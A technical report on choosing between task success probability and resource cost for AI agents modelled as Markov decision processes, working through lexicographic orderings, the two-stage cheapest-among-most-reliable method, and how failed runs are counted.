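# Task success against resource cost in AI agents: which priority orderings are safe to optimise

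## Modelling an agent's task: success, failure and cost

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the results of earlier ones. In the agents now in wide use, a large language model makes these choices. Every run uses resources, and some runs fail, so whoever deploys an agent cares about both the probability that it completes the task and the resources it uses. They need a rule for choosing between options when improving one of these makes the other worse. One such rule, a lexicographic ordering, optimises the first objective and uses the second only to choose between options that tie on the first, much as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when they share the first.

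### A coding agent as a Markov decision process

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

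A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of such a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and known probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. To model tasks that end, *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, adds a cost for each action in each state and a set of goal states, which the process never leaves and where it incurs no further cost. A dead end is a state from which the probability of reaching a goal is zero whatever the agent does.

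In a small invented example, a coding agent must fix a bug. In each attempt, the agent calls a model to write a patch and then runs the test suite, which together use 1 unit of resources. With probability 0.6 the tests pass, which is the goal. With probability 0.3 they fail, and the agent can try again from the same position or give up. With probability 0.1 the attempt destroys something the task needs, such as a file with no backup, and the run stops at a dead end.

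A policy is a rule for choosing each action, possibly depending on the history or on a random draw. An agent that stops after one attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 at a cost of 1. If it may retry once, it succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. Its expected cost is 1.3, because it makes a second attempt only in the 30% of runs where the first reaches neither the goal nor the dead end. If it retries until it reaches one or the other, it succeeds with probability 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.857 at an expected cost of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. No policy in this model has a higher probability of success than that, because every attempt risks the dead end.

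The last calculation is a one-state case of a general formula. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain that moves at random until it stops. If the matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and the vector R holds the probabilities of moving from each of them directly to success, then the success probabilities are the entries of (I − Q)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. In the example, Q is 0.3 and R is 0.6. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies this formula to LLM agents by grouping the steps in their logs into states and counting the transitions. It also tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next one, without the state before it. On held-out logs from seven controlled frameworks, the fitted chains predicted the probability of success by each step to within 0.053. The method has not yet been tried on raw logs from the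 common agent benchmarks.

How well the model fits a real agent depends on the choice of states, which should include little beyond the facts relevant to the next decision. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) replayed 1,721 conversations between agents and simulated telephone customers. The agents had written 18,254 distinct messages, but the conversations passed through only 69 distinct decision states. A controller that chose its moves based on such states, without a language model, solved 79% of the benchmark's tasks.

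An MDP fits coding less neatly. For an agent that resolves issues in SymPy, a mathematics library, Vatsa and Eiers include the last test result and the number of attempts in the state, and the actions include searching, reading, running code, editing and submitting. The state determined what to send in only 15 to 22% of that agent's turns, because most of its work is writing the edits. An MDP of a coding agent therefore models decisions such as whether to test, retry or submit, and treats the quality of the returned code as chance.

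Some facts about a task may be hidden from the agent. In one task from *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a coding agent has to load a data file without knowing its format. It can run a small test, which adds to its cost but reveals one feature of the format, or it can run its code on a guess and risk the cost of a failure. The usual model for such tasks is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent's beliefs about the hidden facts replace the state. The definitions of success and cost stay the same.

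### Where the chance and the cost come from

Identical runs of an AI agent differ, partly because a language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software issues. The share of issues that an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between ten identical passes. The variation persisted at temperature zero, which they attribute to rounding and batching in the software that serves the model and to the environment in which the tools run. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions.

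Those were open-weight models of modest strength, and newer ones can be steadier. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changing web applications, the overall grade of Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three repetitions, against about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. However, an average over many applications can be steady even when the result on a single task varies by chance. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Retrying can solve many of the tasks that an agent solves only sometimes, if something can recognise the successful attempt, but each retry costs money.

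An agent's spending also varies between runs of the same task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 2026) ran eight models four times each on the same set of issues. Some runs used up to thirty times as many tokens as others on the same issue, although the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller spread, 1.34-fold, across reruns of identical task specifications. In Bai and colleagues' data, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, so more expensive runs were not reliably better. High spending within one policy is often a symptom of trouble, such as repeatedly opening and editing the same file, so it is weak evidence of what a different policy would gain by planning to spend more.

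Real agents also tend to keep using tokens where the invented agent above stops. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 issues that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, and for Kimi-K2 the difference was about two million tokens. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task. An agent may therefore not recognise a dead end in the mathematical sense.

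Cost covers whatever the operator wants to economise on. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, count a harness's model calls, input and output tokens, memory operations, tool use and result checking as costs. Ding and colleagues add delay and the burden on the user. De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo (2023), in *Composition of Nondeterministic and Stochastic Services for LTLf Task Specifications*, model an orchestrator that assigns each action to one of several unreliable external services. Each service has its own cost, which may depend on the service's condition. Energy can also count as a cost, measured in kilowatt-hours or money.

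An MDP with a single cost needs all of this in one unit. Vatsa and Eiers let whoever runs the agent choose the unit, and note that a different unit gives a different best policy even when the probabilities are the same. Their study of failed software tests uses dollars: a minute on a Linux machine costs $0.006 and an hour of a developer's time costs $64.44. At these prices, a policy can use a lot of computing to save developer time and still cost less overall.

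The figures also apply only to a particular system. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) projected that the same job on the same model would cost $0.08 a run through one harness and $1.86 through another, at list prices. Most of the gap came from how much of the repeated prompt the provider could reuse at a discount. Changing the harness or the price list can therefore change how policies rank by cost, even when every success probability stays the same.

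### Comparing policies

Two numbers describe a policy π. Its success probability p(π) is the probability that a run reaches a goal state. Its total expected cost C(π) is the average sum of action costs per run, including failed runs. Counting failed runs differently can change the ranking of policies.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both numbers and strictly better on one. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy dominates it. The bug-fixing agent's three policies are all Pareto efficient, because those with higher success also have higher cost. Software that maximises success alone can easily return a dominated policy. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot crossing a slippery grid with holes. Storm, a standard tool for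 analysing MDPs, found a policy with the highest possible probability of reaching the target, but it took 345 steps on average. Another policy with the same probability took 34.

A lexicographic ordering breaks such ties. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) define it as comparing any two lists of numbers by the first entry where they differ and ignoring later entries. This gives two orderings for agents.

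- **Success-first:** π ranks above π′ if p(π) > p(π′), or if p(π) = p(π′) and C(π) < C(π′).
- **Cost-first:** π ranks above π′ if C(π) < C(π′), or if C(π) = C(π′) and p(π) > p(π′).

A policy at the top of either ordering is Pareto efficient, because any policy that dominated it would rank higher.

Both orderings are lexicographic, meaning that the second objective matters only when options tie on the first. Under the success-first ordering, for example, the smallest gain in success probability outweighs any saving in resources. The usual theory of rational choice, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, derives a single utility number from four axioms about preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). One axiom, continuity, requires that if a person ranks three options as best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to that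 person as the middle one. Hausner proved in 1954 that dropping continuity replaces the single number with a list of numbers compared lexicographically. As Shakerinava and colleagues point out, no single score can reproduce a lexicographic ordering over the whole range of possible values.

### Averages and single runs

A lexicographic rule can also rank single outcomes, placing every successful run above every failed one and, within each group, runs that use fewer resources above those that use more. This rule and the success-first ordering over policies can lead to opposite choices, even though they sound alike.

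Suppose that policy A succeeds with probability 0.80 and uses 10 units of resources in every run, while policy B succeeds with probability 0.79 and uses 1. The success-first ordering over policies ranks A first. But if we draw one run of each independently, A's run is the better outcome only when A succeeds and B fails, which happens with probability 0.80 × 0.21 = 0.168. In the other 83% of draws, B's run is better, usually because both succeed and B uses fewer resources. The ordering still favours A because it compares average success rates, and A's is one percentage point higher.

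Research on decisions with several objectives makes a related distinction between two ways of scoring a policy. One averages each objective over runs and then scores the averages. The other scores each complete run and then averages the scores, which *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends where risk or fairness matters. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of an action that yields rewards of either (3, 0) or (0, 3). Its average of (1.5, 1.5) beats a guaranteed (1, 1), but no single run yields a reward on both objectives. According to the survey, scoring the averages suits a policy that the same user runs many times, because the results accumulate, while a patient who gets one course of treatment cares about that single outcome. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the same point with a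 commuter, who has to arrive on time every day and gains little from a good average journey.

Lexicographic methods for MDPs mostly rank policies by averages. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), for example, compares lists of expected costs, and only among policies that complete the task with probability one. Averages make sense for an operator with thousands of similar tickets, but less so for the owner of a single urgent one.

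### Four plans

This report uses four invented plans for one task as a common test case. In the plan called Nothing, the agent declines the task. In Small, it makes one cheap attempt. Medium adds tests and a few retries. In Large, the agent runs many attempts on the most expensive model and checks them all.

| Plan | Success probability | Total expected cost (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
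| Small | 0.90 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 3 |
| Large | 0.971 | 40 |

All four are Pareto efficient, so the choice between them must rest on something else, such as the stakes of the task. Kolobov and colleagues contrast a traveller who may miss a concert with climbers on Everest. The traveller can lose no more than the price of the ticket, and sensibly chooses a cheap flight with a risky connection over a private jet. The climbers put no finite price on their lives, so they maximise the chance of success first and consider cost second. Most tasks that people give to software agents fall between these two cases.

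The question is which ordering picks a sensible plan from such a table, with or without a budget or a required minimum of success, and whether it can lower reliability without anyone noticing. This can happen because cost is easier to observe than success probability. Each run has a measurable cost, but it only succeeds or fails, and the log doesn't show how likely it was to succeed. An operator who moves from Medium to Small sees the saving at once, but has to count failures over many runs to discover that the failure rate has risen from 3% to 10%.

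## Computing the cheapest policy among the most reliable

We can apply the success-first ordering to four plans by comparing them in a table, but an MDP has too many policies for that. An MDP with 50 states and three actions in each has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, policies that fix one action per state, and infinitely many more that depend on the history or on a random draw. A practical method therefore has to work on states and actions instead of listing policies.

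*Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) traces this problem to two papers from 2012, one of them by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld. Both look for the cheapest policy among those that maximise the probability of reaching the goal. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2023) solve the problem with two standard calculations. The first finds which actions preserve the best possible chance of success, and the second finds the shortest way to the goal using only those actions. They measure cost in steps and count only successful runs, so they minimise cost conditional on success.

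### The two stages by hand

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and can start with one of three actions. It can patch at once, which succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise destroys data that the task needs. It can diagnose the bug, which is equally likely to be easy or hard. Or it can reread the code, which leaves its state unchanged. After a diagnosis, the agent always fixes an easy bug in one step. Each attempt at a hard bug succeeds with probability 0.3, changes nothing with probability 0.5 and leads to a dead end with probability 0.2.

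The first stage computes Val(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s under any policy. Val is 1 at the goal and 0 at a dead end. Everywhere else it equals the best average over next states that any action offers:

Val(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · Val(s′)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. An easy bug has Val 1. For a hard bug, Val = 0.3 + 0.5 × Val, which gives 0.6. At the start, patching at once gives 0.7 and diagnosing gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so Val is the larger value, 0.8.

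The method then keeps an action only if the average Val of the next state equals Val of the current one. Patching at once fails this test because it lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7. Diagnosing passes, as does rereading, which returns the agent to a state with the same Val. The method also removes states with Val zero, including the dead end.

After these deletions, the probabilities for a hard bug add up to only 0.8. The method repairs this by reweighting every remaining transition:

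P′(s, a, s′) = P(s, a, s′) · Val(s′) / Val(s)

The new probabilities always add up to one, because for a kept action the average of Val(s′) is exactly Val(s).

| State | Action | Original probabilities | Average Val of next state | Reweighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Patch at once | goal 0.7, dead end 0.3 | 0.7 | action removed |
| Start | Diagnose | easy 0.5, hard 0.5 | 0.8 | easy 0.625, hard 0.375 |
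| Start | Reread | start 1 | 0.8 | start 1 |
| Easy | Fix | goal 1 | 1 | goal 1 |
| Hard | Attempt | goal 0.3, hard 0.5, dead end 0.2 | 0.6 | goal 0.5, hard 0.5 |

The reweighted numbers are for the runs that succeed. Half of all diagnosed bugs are easy, but easy bugs make up 62.5% of the successes because some runs on hard bugs fail.

The second stage minimises the expected number of steps in this pruned process. Fixing an easy bug takes 1 step, and fixing a hard one takes L steps on average, where L = 1 + 0.5 × L, so L = 2. Diagnosing and then fixing therefore takes an average of 1 + 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 2 = 2.375 steps. Rereading first only adds steps, so the method returns the policy that diagnoses immediately.

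Counting runs in the original process gives the same figure. Of 1,000 diagnosed bugs, 500 are easy, and the agent fixes each in 2 steps, including the diagnosis. It fixes 300 of the 500 hard ones, in 3 steps on average. The mean over the 800 successes is (500 × 2 + 300 × 3)/800 = 2.375 steps.

### Policies that postpone the goal

The second stage must do more than save steps, because an agent can use only the actions kept by the first stage and still never succeed. For example, an agent that rereads the code forever uses only kept actions but never fixes the bug. At every moment it could still succeed with probability 0.8, so no single action is a mistake, yet its success probability is zero. De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo (2026), in *Stochastic service composition for ʟᴛʟf reachability and safety tasks*, call such policies "deferral" policies.

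The second stage removes policies that have any positive probability of postponing the goal for ever. Each step uses resources, and a run that never ends has infinite length, so these policies have infinite expected length. For example, if the agent tosses a coin at the start and either rereads for ever or diagnoses, its success probability is 0.4. In the pruned process it reaches the goal half the time, and its expected length is infinite. Diagnosing without the coin toss has a shorter expected length of 2.375 steps.

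Postponement also makes the first stage harder to compute. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) uses value iteration to find both the highest success probability and the lowest expected cost. Value iteration starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the best average over the next states. If the guesses start at 0, with 1 at the goal, the start state in the example rises through 0.7, 0.725 and 0.7625 towards 0.8. If they start at 1, the start state stays at 1 forever, because rereading leads back to the same state and so has that state's current value. The equation Val = max(0.7, 0.8, Val) holds for every number from 0.8 to 1, and only the smallest is the true probability.

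Fast planners often start from optimistic guesses, because these let them skip large parts of a problem. Steinmetz and colleagues describe a remedy from Kolobov and co-workers called FRET (find, revise, eliminate traps), which searches for a solution, looks for loops that do not pass through the goal, forbids them and searches again. Steinmetz and colleagues wrote a variant that checks only the loops in the current policy, which increased the number of problems solved by 32% in tests on 1,089 planning problems. The trouble does not arise in processes without loops, such as those where every action uses up part of a fixed budget.

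Stopping value iteration too soon can produce a less reliable policy, even when the starting guess is low. After one round, the estimated success probability for the hard bug in the example is 0.3, so the estimate for diagnosing is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. A program that stopped there would keep immediate patching as an option, discard diagnosing, and report 0.7 as the best achievable success probability, with no sign in its output that 0.8 was possible.

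Free actions are a more serious hazard. Suppose rereading costs nothing, perhaps because the operator counts only paid model calls. Rereading forever then has a total cost of 0, less than the cost of any policy that fixes the bug. A second stage that only added up costs would select this policy, and the success probability would fall from 0.8 to 0. Some software avoids this by assigning an infinite cost to any run that misses the goal, but a custom planner may not.

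The published methods exclude this case by assumption. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* requires every step to have a strictly positive cost on every objective. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues extend their result to other costs if these are positive. They also conjecture that the second objective could be any measurable quantity if the second stage considers only policies that reach the goal with probability one in the pruned process. An operator whose agent has zero-cost actions needs that extra condition. Giving every step a small positive cost would also rule out endless postponement, but it could change which policy is cheapest.

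### Why the result is correct

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the returned policy has the highest success probability and, among policies with that probability, the lowest expected length of a successful run. Their proof has to relate the pruned process, where the method minimises expected length, to the original process.

First, pruning removes no optimal policy. Pruned actions lower Val, so any policy that sometimes takes one would do better if it switched at that point to the best available continuation, and is therefore not optimal.

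Next, consider a successful run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where sₙ is a goal. Reweighting multiplies its probability by

Val(s₁)/Val(s₀) × Val(s₂)/Val(s₁) × … × Val(sₙ)/Val(sₙ₋₁)

The intermediate values cancel, leaving Val(sₙ)/Val(s₀), and Val(sₙ) is 1. Every successful run therefore becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/Val(s₀). In the example, this factor is 1.25, so the probability of the run that diagnoses and fixes an easy bug rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

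A policy that uses only kept actions and succeeds with probability p in the original process therefore reaches the goal with probability p/Val(s₀) in the pruned one. This probability equals one exactly when the policy is optimal. An optimal policy's successful runs keep their relative frequencies, so its expected length in the pruned process equals the average length of its successful runs in the original.

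Some optimal policy has a finite expected length in the pruned process, so the policy with the shortest expected length there does too. That policy therefore reaches the goal with probability one there, which makes it optimal in the original process, and no other optimal policy has shorter successful runs on average.

At this point, the published proof includes the claim that every optimal policy has a finite expected length, which is too strong. Suppose that the agent tosses a coin until it lands heads, rereads the code 2ᵏ times if that took k tosses, and then diagnoses the bug. It still succeeds with probability 0.8. But each possible k adds 2⁻ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 1 to the expected number of rereadings, so the total is infinite. The theorem still holds, since the argument needs only one optimal policy with a finite expected length. One always exists, because in a finite process, a policy that depends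 only on the current state and reaches the goal with probability one does so in finite expected time.

### Why it is fast

The method takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the MDP. This is because it can use linear programming, which minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities. For the first stage, the program has one non-negative number x(s) per state, fixed at 1 for goals. It minimises the sum of all x(s), while requiring each x(s) to be at least the average value of x in the next state for every action available in s. There is one inequality for each action in each state, so the program is about as large as the MDP, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Minimising the sum also selects 0.8 in the example rather than the larger, false solutions.

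Pruning and reweighting take one pass over the transitions. The second stage is a stochastic shortest path problem, where the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Linear programming solves this stage too. The resulting policy can choose one fixed action in each state, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

Both stages can also run on existing software. In 2023, Storm could minimise the expected cost of reaching a target only if some policy reached it with probability one. Reweighting turns any solvable task into one where such a policy exists, so two calls to Storm or the similar tool PRISM are enough. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues wrote at the time that no such tool offered the combined objective directly. The feature list of Storm, whose version 1.13.0 appeared in May 2026, includes multi-objective analysis and conditional probabilities.

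Repeating the pruning extends the construction to longer priority lists. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give the example of putting safety first, reaching the target second and saving time third.

### How much the second stage saves

To measure what the second stage contributes, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used Frozen Lake, the standard test problem behind their example of a robot on a slippery grid with holes. The robot usually moves in the chosen direction, but it may slip to either side, never backwards. With no walls nearby, the intended move is ten times as likely as a slip to a given side.

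They generated 100 random layouts of 10 by 10 cells. Walls surrounded each grid, each inner cell had a 10% chance of being a wall, and each remaining cell had a 10% chance of being a hole. The start and target were random. For each layout, they computed one policy with the two-stage method and another with Storm, set to maximise only the probability of reaching the target. Both policies had the highest possible success probability, so they differed only in the number of steps.

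In the layout described earlier, where Storm's policy takes 345 steps and the two-stage policy takes 34, Storm's policy sends the robot round a 6 by 3 area until it slips out. The two-stage policy also takes some detours, since the shortest path has only 10 steps. At one cell, moving right would risk a slip into the hole below, so the robot repeatedly moves up and comes back until it slips to the right. This takes more steps but keeps the robot out of the hole, because success has priority over step count.

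Storm's policy took at least twice as many steps in nine out of ten layouts, at least ten times as many in 69% and at least a thousand times as many in 23%. Four of the layouts show the range:

| Layout | Highest success probability | Shortest path | Steps, two-stage method | Steps, Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 9 | 76.48 | 76.48 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.44 | 34.47 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 5 | 112.69 | 9,367.02 |
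| 10 | 0.91 | 5 | 12.89 | 149,357.57 |

The comparison is uneven because Storm was set to maximise success, not to save steps. It shows how many extra steps an agent can take when an operator maximises success and leaves the software to break ties. Another program might break them in a way that wastes fewer steps. The grid also suits the method because it produces many ties. Wherever no hole is within reach, every move preserves the chance of success. A coding agent also has some moves that preserve it, such as reading a file or rerunning a test, but how many depends on the task.

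Wasted steps can cause failures when runs have a time limit. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues mention that a needlessly long policy is of little use to learning methods that simulate a fixed number of steps. Deployed agents usually have limits too. Storm's policy for layout 10 succeeds with probability 0.91 if it can run forever, but a limit of a few thousand steps could cut off many of the runs that would have succeeded. An operator who ignores the number of steps can therefore lose some reliability, and the calculated success probability will not reflect the loss.

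### From steps to services

De Giacomo and colleagues apply the method to their orchestrator of external services, a problem closer to that of an agent with tools. Each service has an internal state, which changes at random when the service acts, and a set of final states in which it may be left when the work ends. At each step, the orchestrator chooses an action and a service to perform it, and the states of the other services do not change.

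They also replace the goal state with a formula. Many tasks depend on the order of events, which a single state of the world need not record. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, can describe such tasks, with operators such as ○ ("at the next step") and U ("until"). In their running example, three robots look after a garden. They must clean at least once, and then water the plants and pluck the ripe fruit in either order:

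clean ∧ ○(clean U ((water ∧ ○pluck) ∨ (pluck ∧ ○water)))

A run succeeds when its actions satisfy the formula and every service is in a final state. Suppose robot 1 cleans, then robot 2 waters and plucks. The formula now holds, but robot 2 is full of fruit, so the run succeeds only after robot 2 unloads. The cost of unloading is part of the cost of the task.

The solution has four steps:

1. A translation procedure turns the formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the actions one by one and keeps track of how much of the task is complete.
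2. The automaton and the services combine into one MDP. Each of its states records the progress of the task and the condition of every service, and each of its actions is a pair of an action and a service.
3. The two-stage method finds the best policy for this MDP, with the cost of the services in place of the number of steps.
4. The policy translates directly back into instructions for the orchestrator.

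Robots 2 and 3 can both pluck fruit, and robot 3 is cheaper. But each time robot 3 plucks, it has a 0.1 probability of entering a state from which it can never return to a final one. If everything else is certain to succeed, Val is 1 before the plucking and 0.9 on average after robot 3 is given the job. The first stage removes that choice before considering cost, so the policy never assigns plucking to robot 3, however large the saving. De Giacomo and colleagues reject a weighted sum of success and cost because it blurs the two objectives. Such a sum would pick robot 3 whenever the saving exceeded a tenth of the value of a finished garden.

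The same MDP can also show whether a task is certain to succeed, but a success probability of one does not guarantee success in every possible run. De Giacomo and colleagues state in a theorem that the two are equivalent. They suggest that someone who knows only which outcomes are possible can assign them arbitrary probabilities and check whether the maximum success probability is one. This check can give the wrong answer when a service either completes a request or leaves it pending. With any positive chance of completion, an orchestrator that keeps retrying succeeds with probability one. Yet a run in which the service never completes the request is still possible, and it will occur if the service is permanently down.

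The 2023 preprint by De Giacomo and colleagues handles unknown probabilities more safely. It treats the task as a game against the services and looks for an orchestrator that completes the task whatever the services do. The calculation starts with a list of the states in which the task is complete. Each round adds the states where the orchestrator has a choice that leads to a listed state however the services respond. The drawback is that the method rejects any plan that depends on retries eventually working, because a service could stay pending for ever.

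### The size of the combined model

Both stages take time polynomial in the size of the combined MDP, but that MDP can be enormous. Ten services with four states each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint states, and the computation must cover each of them at every stage of progress on the task. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so the worst-case time is too. That time is also exponential in the number of services and polynomial in the size of each service.

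These are upper limits, and many useful formulas have small automata. The garden's automaton needs to record only whether the cleaning is done and which of the other two jobs came first. The effect of the number of services is harder to avoid, since even idle services count. An operator can shorten the calculation by leaving out services that seem unlikely to be useful, but the resulting policy is then the most reliable only among those the remaining services allow, and its success probability may be lower than the full set could achieve.

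De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the framework with a factory that assembles electric motors. The parts can arrive in any order before assembly, a running-in test must follow assembly, at most one of two further tests may take place, and painting is optional. The services are machines and human operators. A machine needs configuring and can break down, but it can be repaired. A human operator who fails an operation enters a state they cannot leave.

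That last assumption would determine many assignments. If a machine and a person can both do a job, the success-first ordering assigns it to the machine, even if the person fails once in a million attempts and the machine needs constant, expensive repairs. A factory could assign another worker, so the preference comes from how the model represents people. Anyone who models an agent's tools has to make similar choices, such as whether a failed service call is a dead end or a delay.

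The case study is conceptual. It uses no data and gives its probabilities and costs as symbols without values. De Giacomo and colleagues leave an implementation in PRISM or Storm to future work. They prove that their method finds the cheapest of the most reliable orchestrators, but they do not measure how much money it would save in a factory or how large a factory it could handle.

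## Counting the cost of runs that fail

The two-stage method of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues maximises the probability of success, then minimises the cost of the successful runs. When even the most reliable policy sometimes fails, the second stage could instead minimise the cost of all runs, including those that fail. Two policies with the same success probability can rank in opposite orders under these two objectives.

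### Three ways to count

Let p be a policy's success probability, S the average cost of its successful runs and F the average cost of its failed ones. The table gives three ways to combine them. The last column shows the result of each for the agent that diagnoses a bug before fixing it, which has p = 0.8, S = 2.375 steps and F = 3 steps.

| Count | Formula | Diagnosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cost | S | 2.375 |
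| Total expected cost | pS + (1 − p)F | 2.5 |
| Cost per completed task | S + F(1 − p)/p | 3.125 |

Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, used a criterion called S3P, which selects the policy with the lowest cost conditional on success among those with the highest success probability. In the same year, Kolobov and colleagues defined iSSPUDE, a criterion for shortest-path problems with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty for reaching one. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026) note in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* that the two criteria have the same optimal policies if every action has a positive cost.

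Trevizan and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, keep the first objective but use total expected cost for the second, a criterion they call min-cost given max-prob (MCMP). It counts the cost of a failed run only up to the first dead end. Without that cut-off, an agent that kept incurring costs after reaching a dead end would have an infinite expected cost. If no policy could avoid dead ends, this would be true of every policy, and cost could not be used to choose between them. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes the cut-off as an action for giving up, which ends the run once the goal is out of reach.

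Cost per completed task is the total expected cost of an attempt divided by p, the probability that it succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) derives this by supposing that someone repeats a task until it succeeds. If attempts are independent, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is infinite when p is zero. The derivation doesn't fit an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file, because nobody can repeat that task. But the ratio also applies to a stream of different tasks, where it is total spending divided by the number completed. *SkillJuror* (2026), a study of how agents use written skills, computes it this way.

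Among policies with the same success probability, dividing by p doesn't change the ranking, so the choice is between conditional cost and total expected cost. Among policies with different success probabilities, cost per completed task can hide a large difference in reliability. The bug-fixing agent succeeds with probability 0.6 if it makes one attempt, 0.78 with one retry and 0.857 with unlimited retries, but its cost per completed task is about 1.67 in all three cases (1/0.6, 1.3/0.78 and 1.43/0.857). Choosing a model by this measure carries the same risk. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the model with the lowest cost per successful attempt came third on cost per task solved in all 20 trials.

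### Equal success, opposite rankings

In an invented example, two policies each succeed with probability 1/3. The first has a conditional cost of 16/3 and a total expected cost of 10/3, while the second has a value of 4 for both. The average cost of a failed run can be calculated from these numbers. On average, 900 runs of each policy would give the following results.

| | First policy | Second policy |
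|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 300 | 300 |
| Average cost of a successful run | 16/3 | 4 |
| Cost of all successful runs | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Failed runs | 600 | 600 |
| Average cost of a failed run | 7/3 | 4 |
| Cost of all failed runs | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| Cost of all runs | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| Cost per completed task | 10 | 12 |

The two policies are equally reliable, completing the same number of tasks, so the choice between them affects only cost. S3P selects the second because its successful runs are 25% cheaper. MCMP selects the first because it costs 600 units less overall.

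Such cases arise easily when an agent can choose the order of its work. Suppose a task needs a test environment, which costs 9 units to build, and access to an outside service, which costs 1 unit to request. The service grants access in a third of cases, and a refusal is final. An agent that requests access first spends 1 unit in every run and 9 more in a third of them, so its expected cost is 4. An agent that builds first spends 10 units every time. Both agents have a conditional cost of 10, because a successful run needs both steps, so S3P ranks them equally.

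Now suppose that the request costs only 0.9 units if the agent makes it once the environment is finished. Building first then has a conditional cost of 9.9 units, so S3P ranks it above requesting first. Building first uses 0.1 units less than requesting first on each successful run, but 8.9 units more on each failed one. This raises the average cost of a run from 4 units to 9.9.

Conditional cost does not limit this kind of waste. If an agent used 100 more units in every failed run, its success probability and conditional cost would stay the same. Selecting or training an agent on conditional cost therefore gives it no incentive to do the risky step early, or to stop when the task has become impossible.

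### The case for ignoring failed runs

Teichteil-Königsbuch objects that counting failed runs can lead a planner towards failure. Roche and colleagues give an example. A safe route always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky route reaches it with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise hits a dead end after spending only 5. With a penalty of 10 for the dead end, the risky route has an expected cost of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19, so a planner that minimises expected cost chooses it. This expected cost is below 20 only because the failed runs cost so little. The risky route is worse in both respects that Roche and colleagues care about, since it fails more often and its successful runs cost more.

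This is a strong objection to minimising total cost alone, but a weak one to MCMP. MCMP compares costs only among policies with the highest success probability, so it excludes the risky route regardless of cost. Failing more often therefore cannot improve a policy's MCMP ranking, though using fewer resources in failed runs can, which a deployer would usually want.

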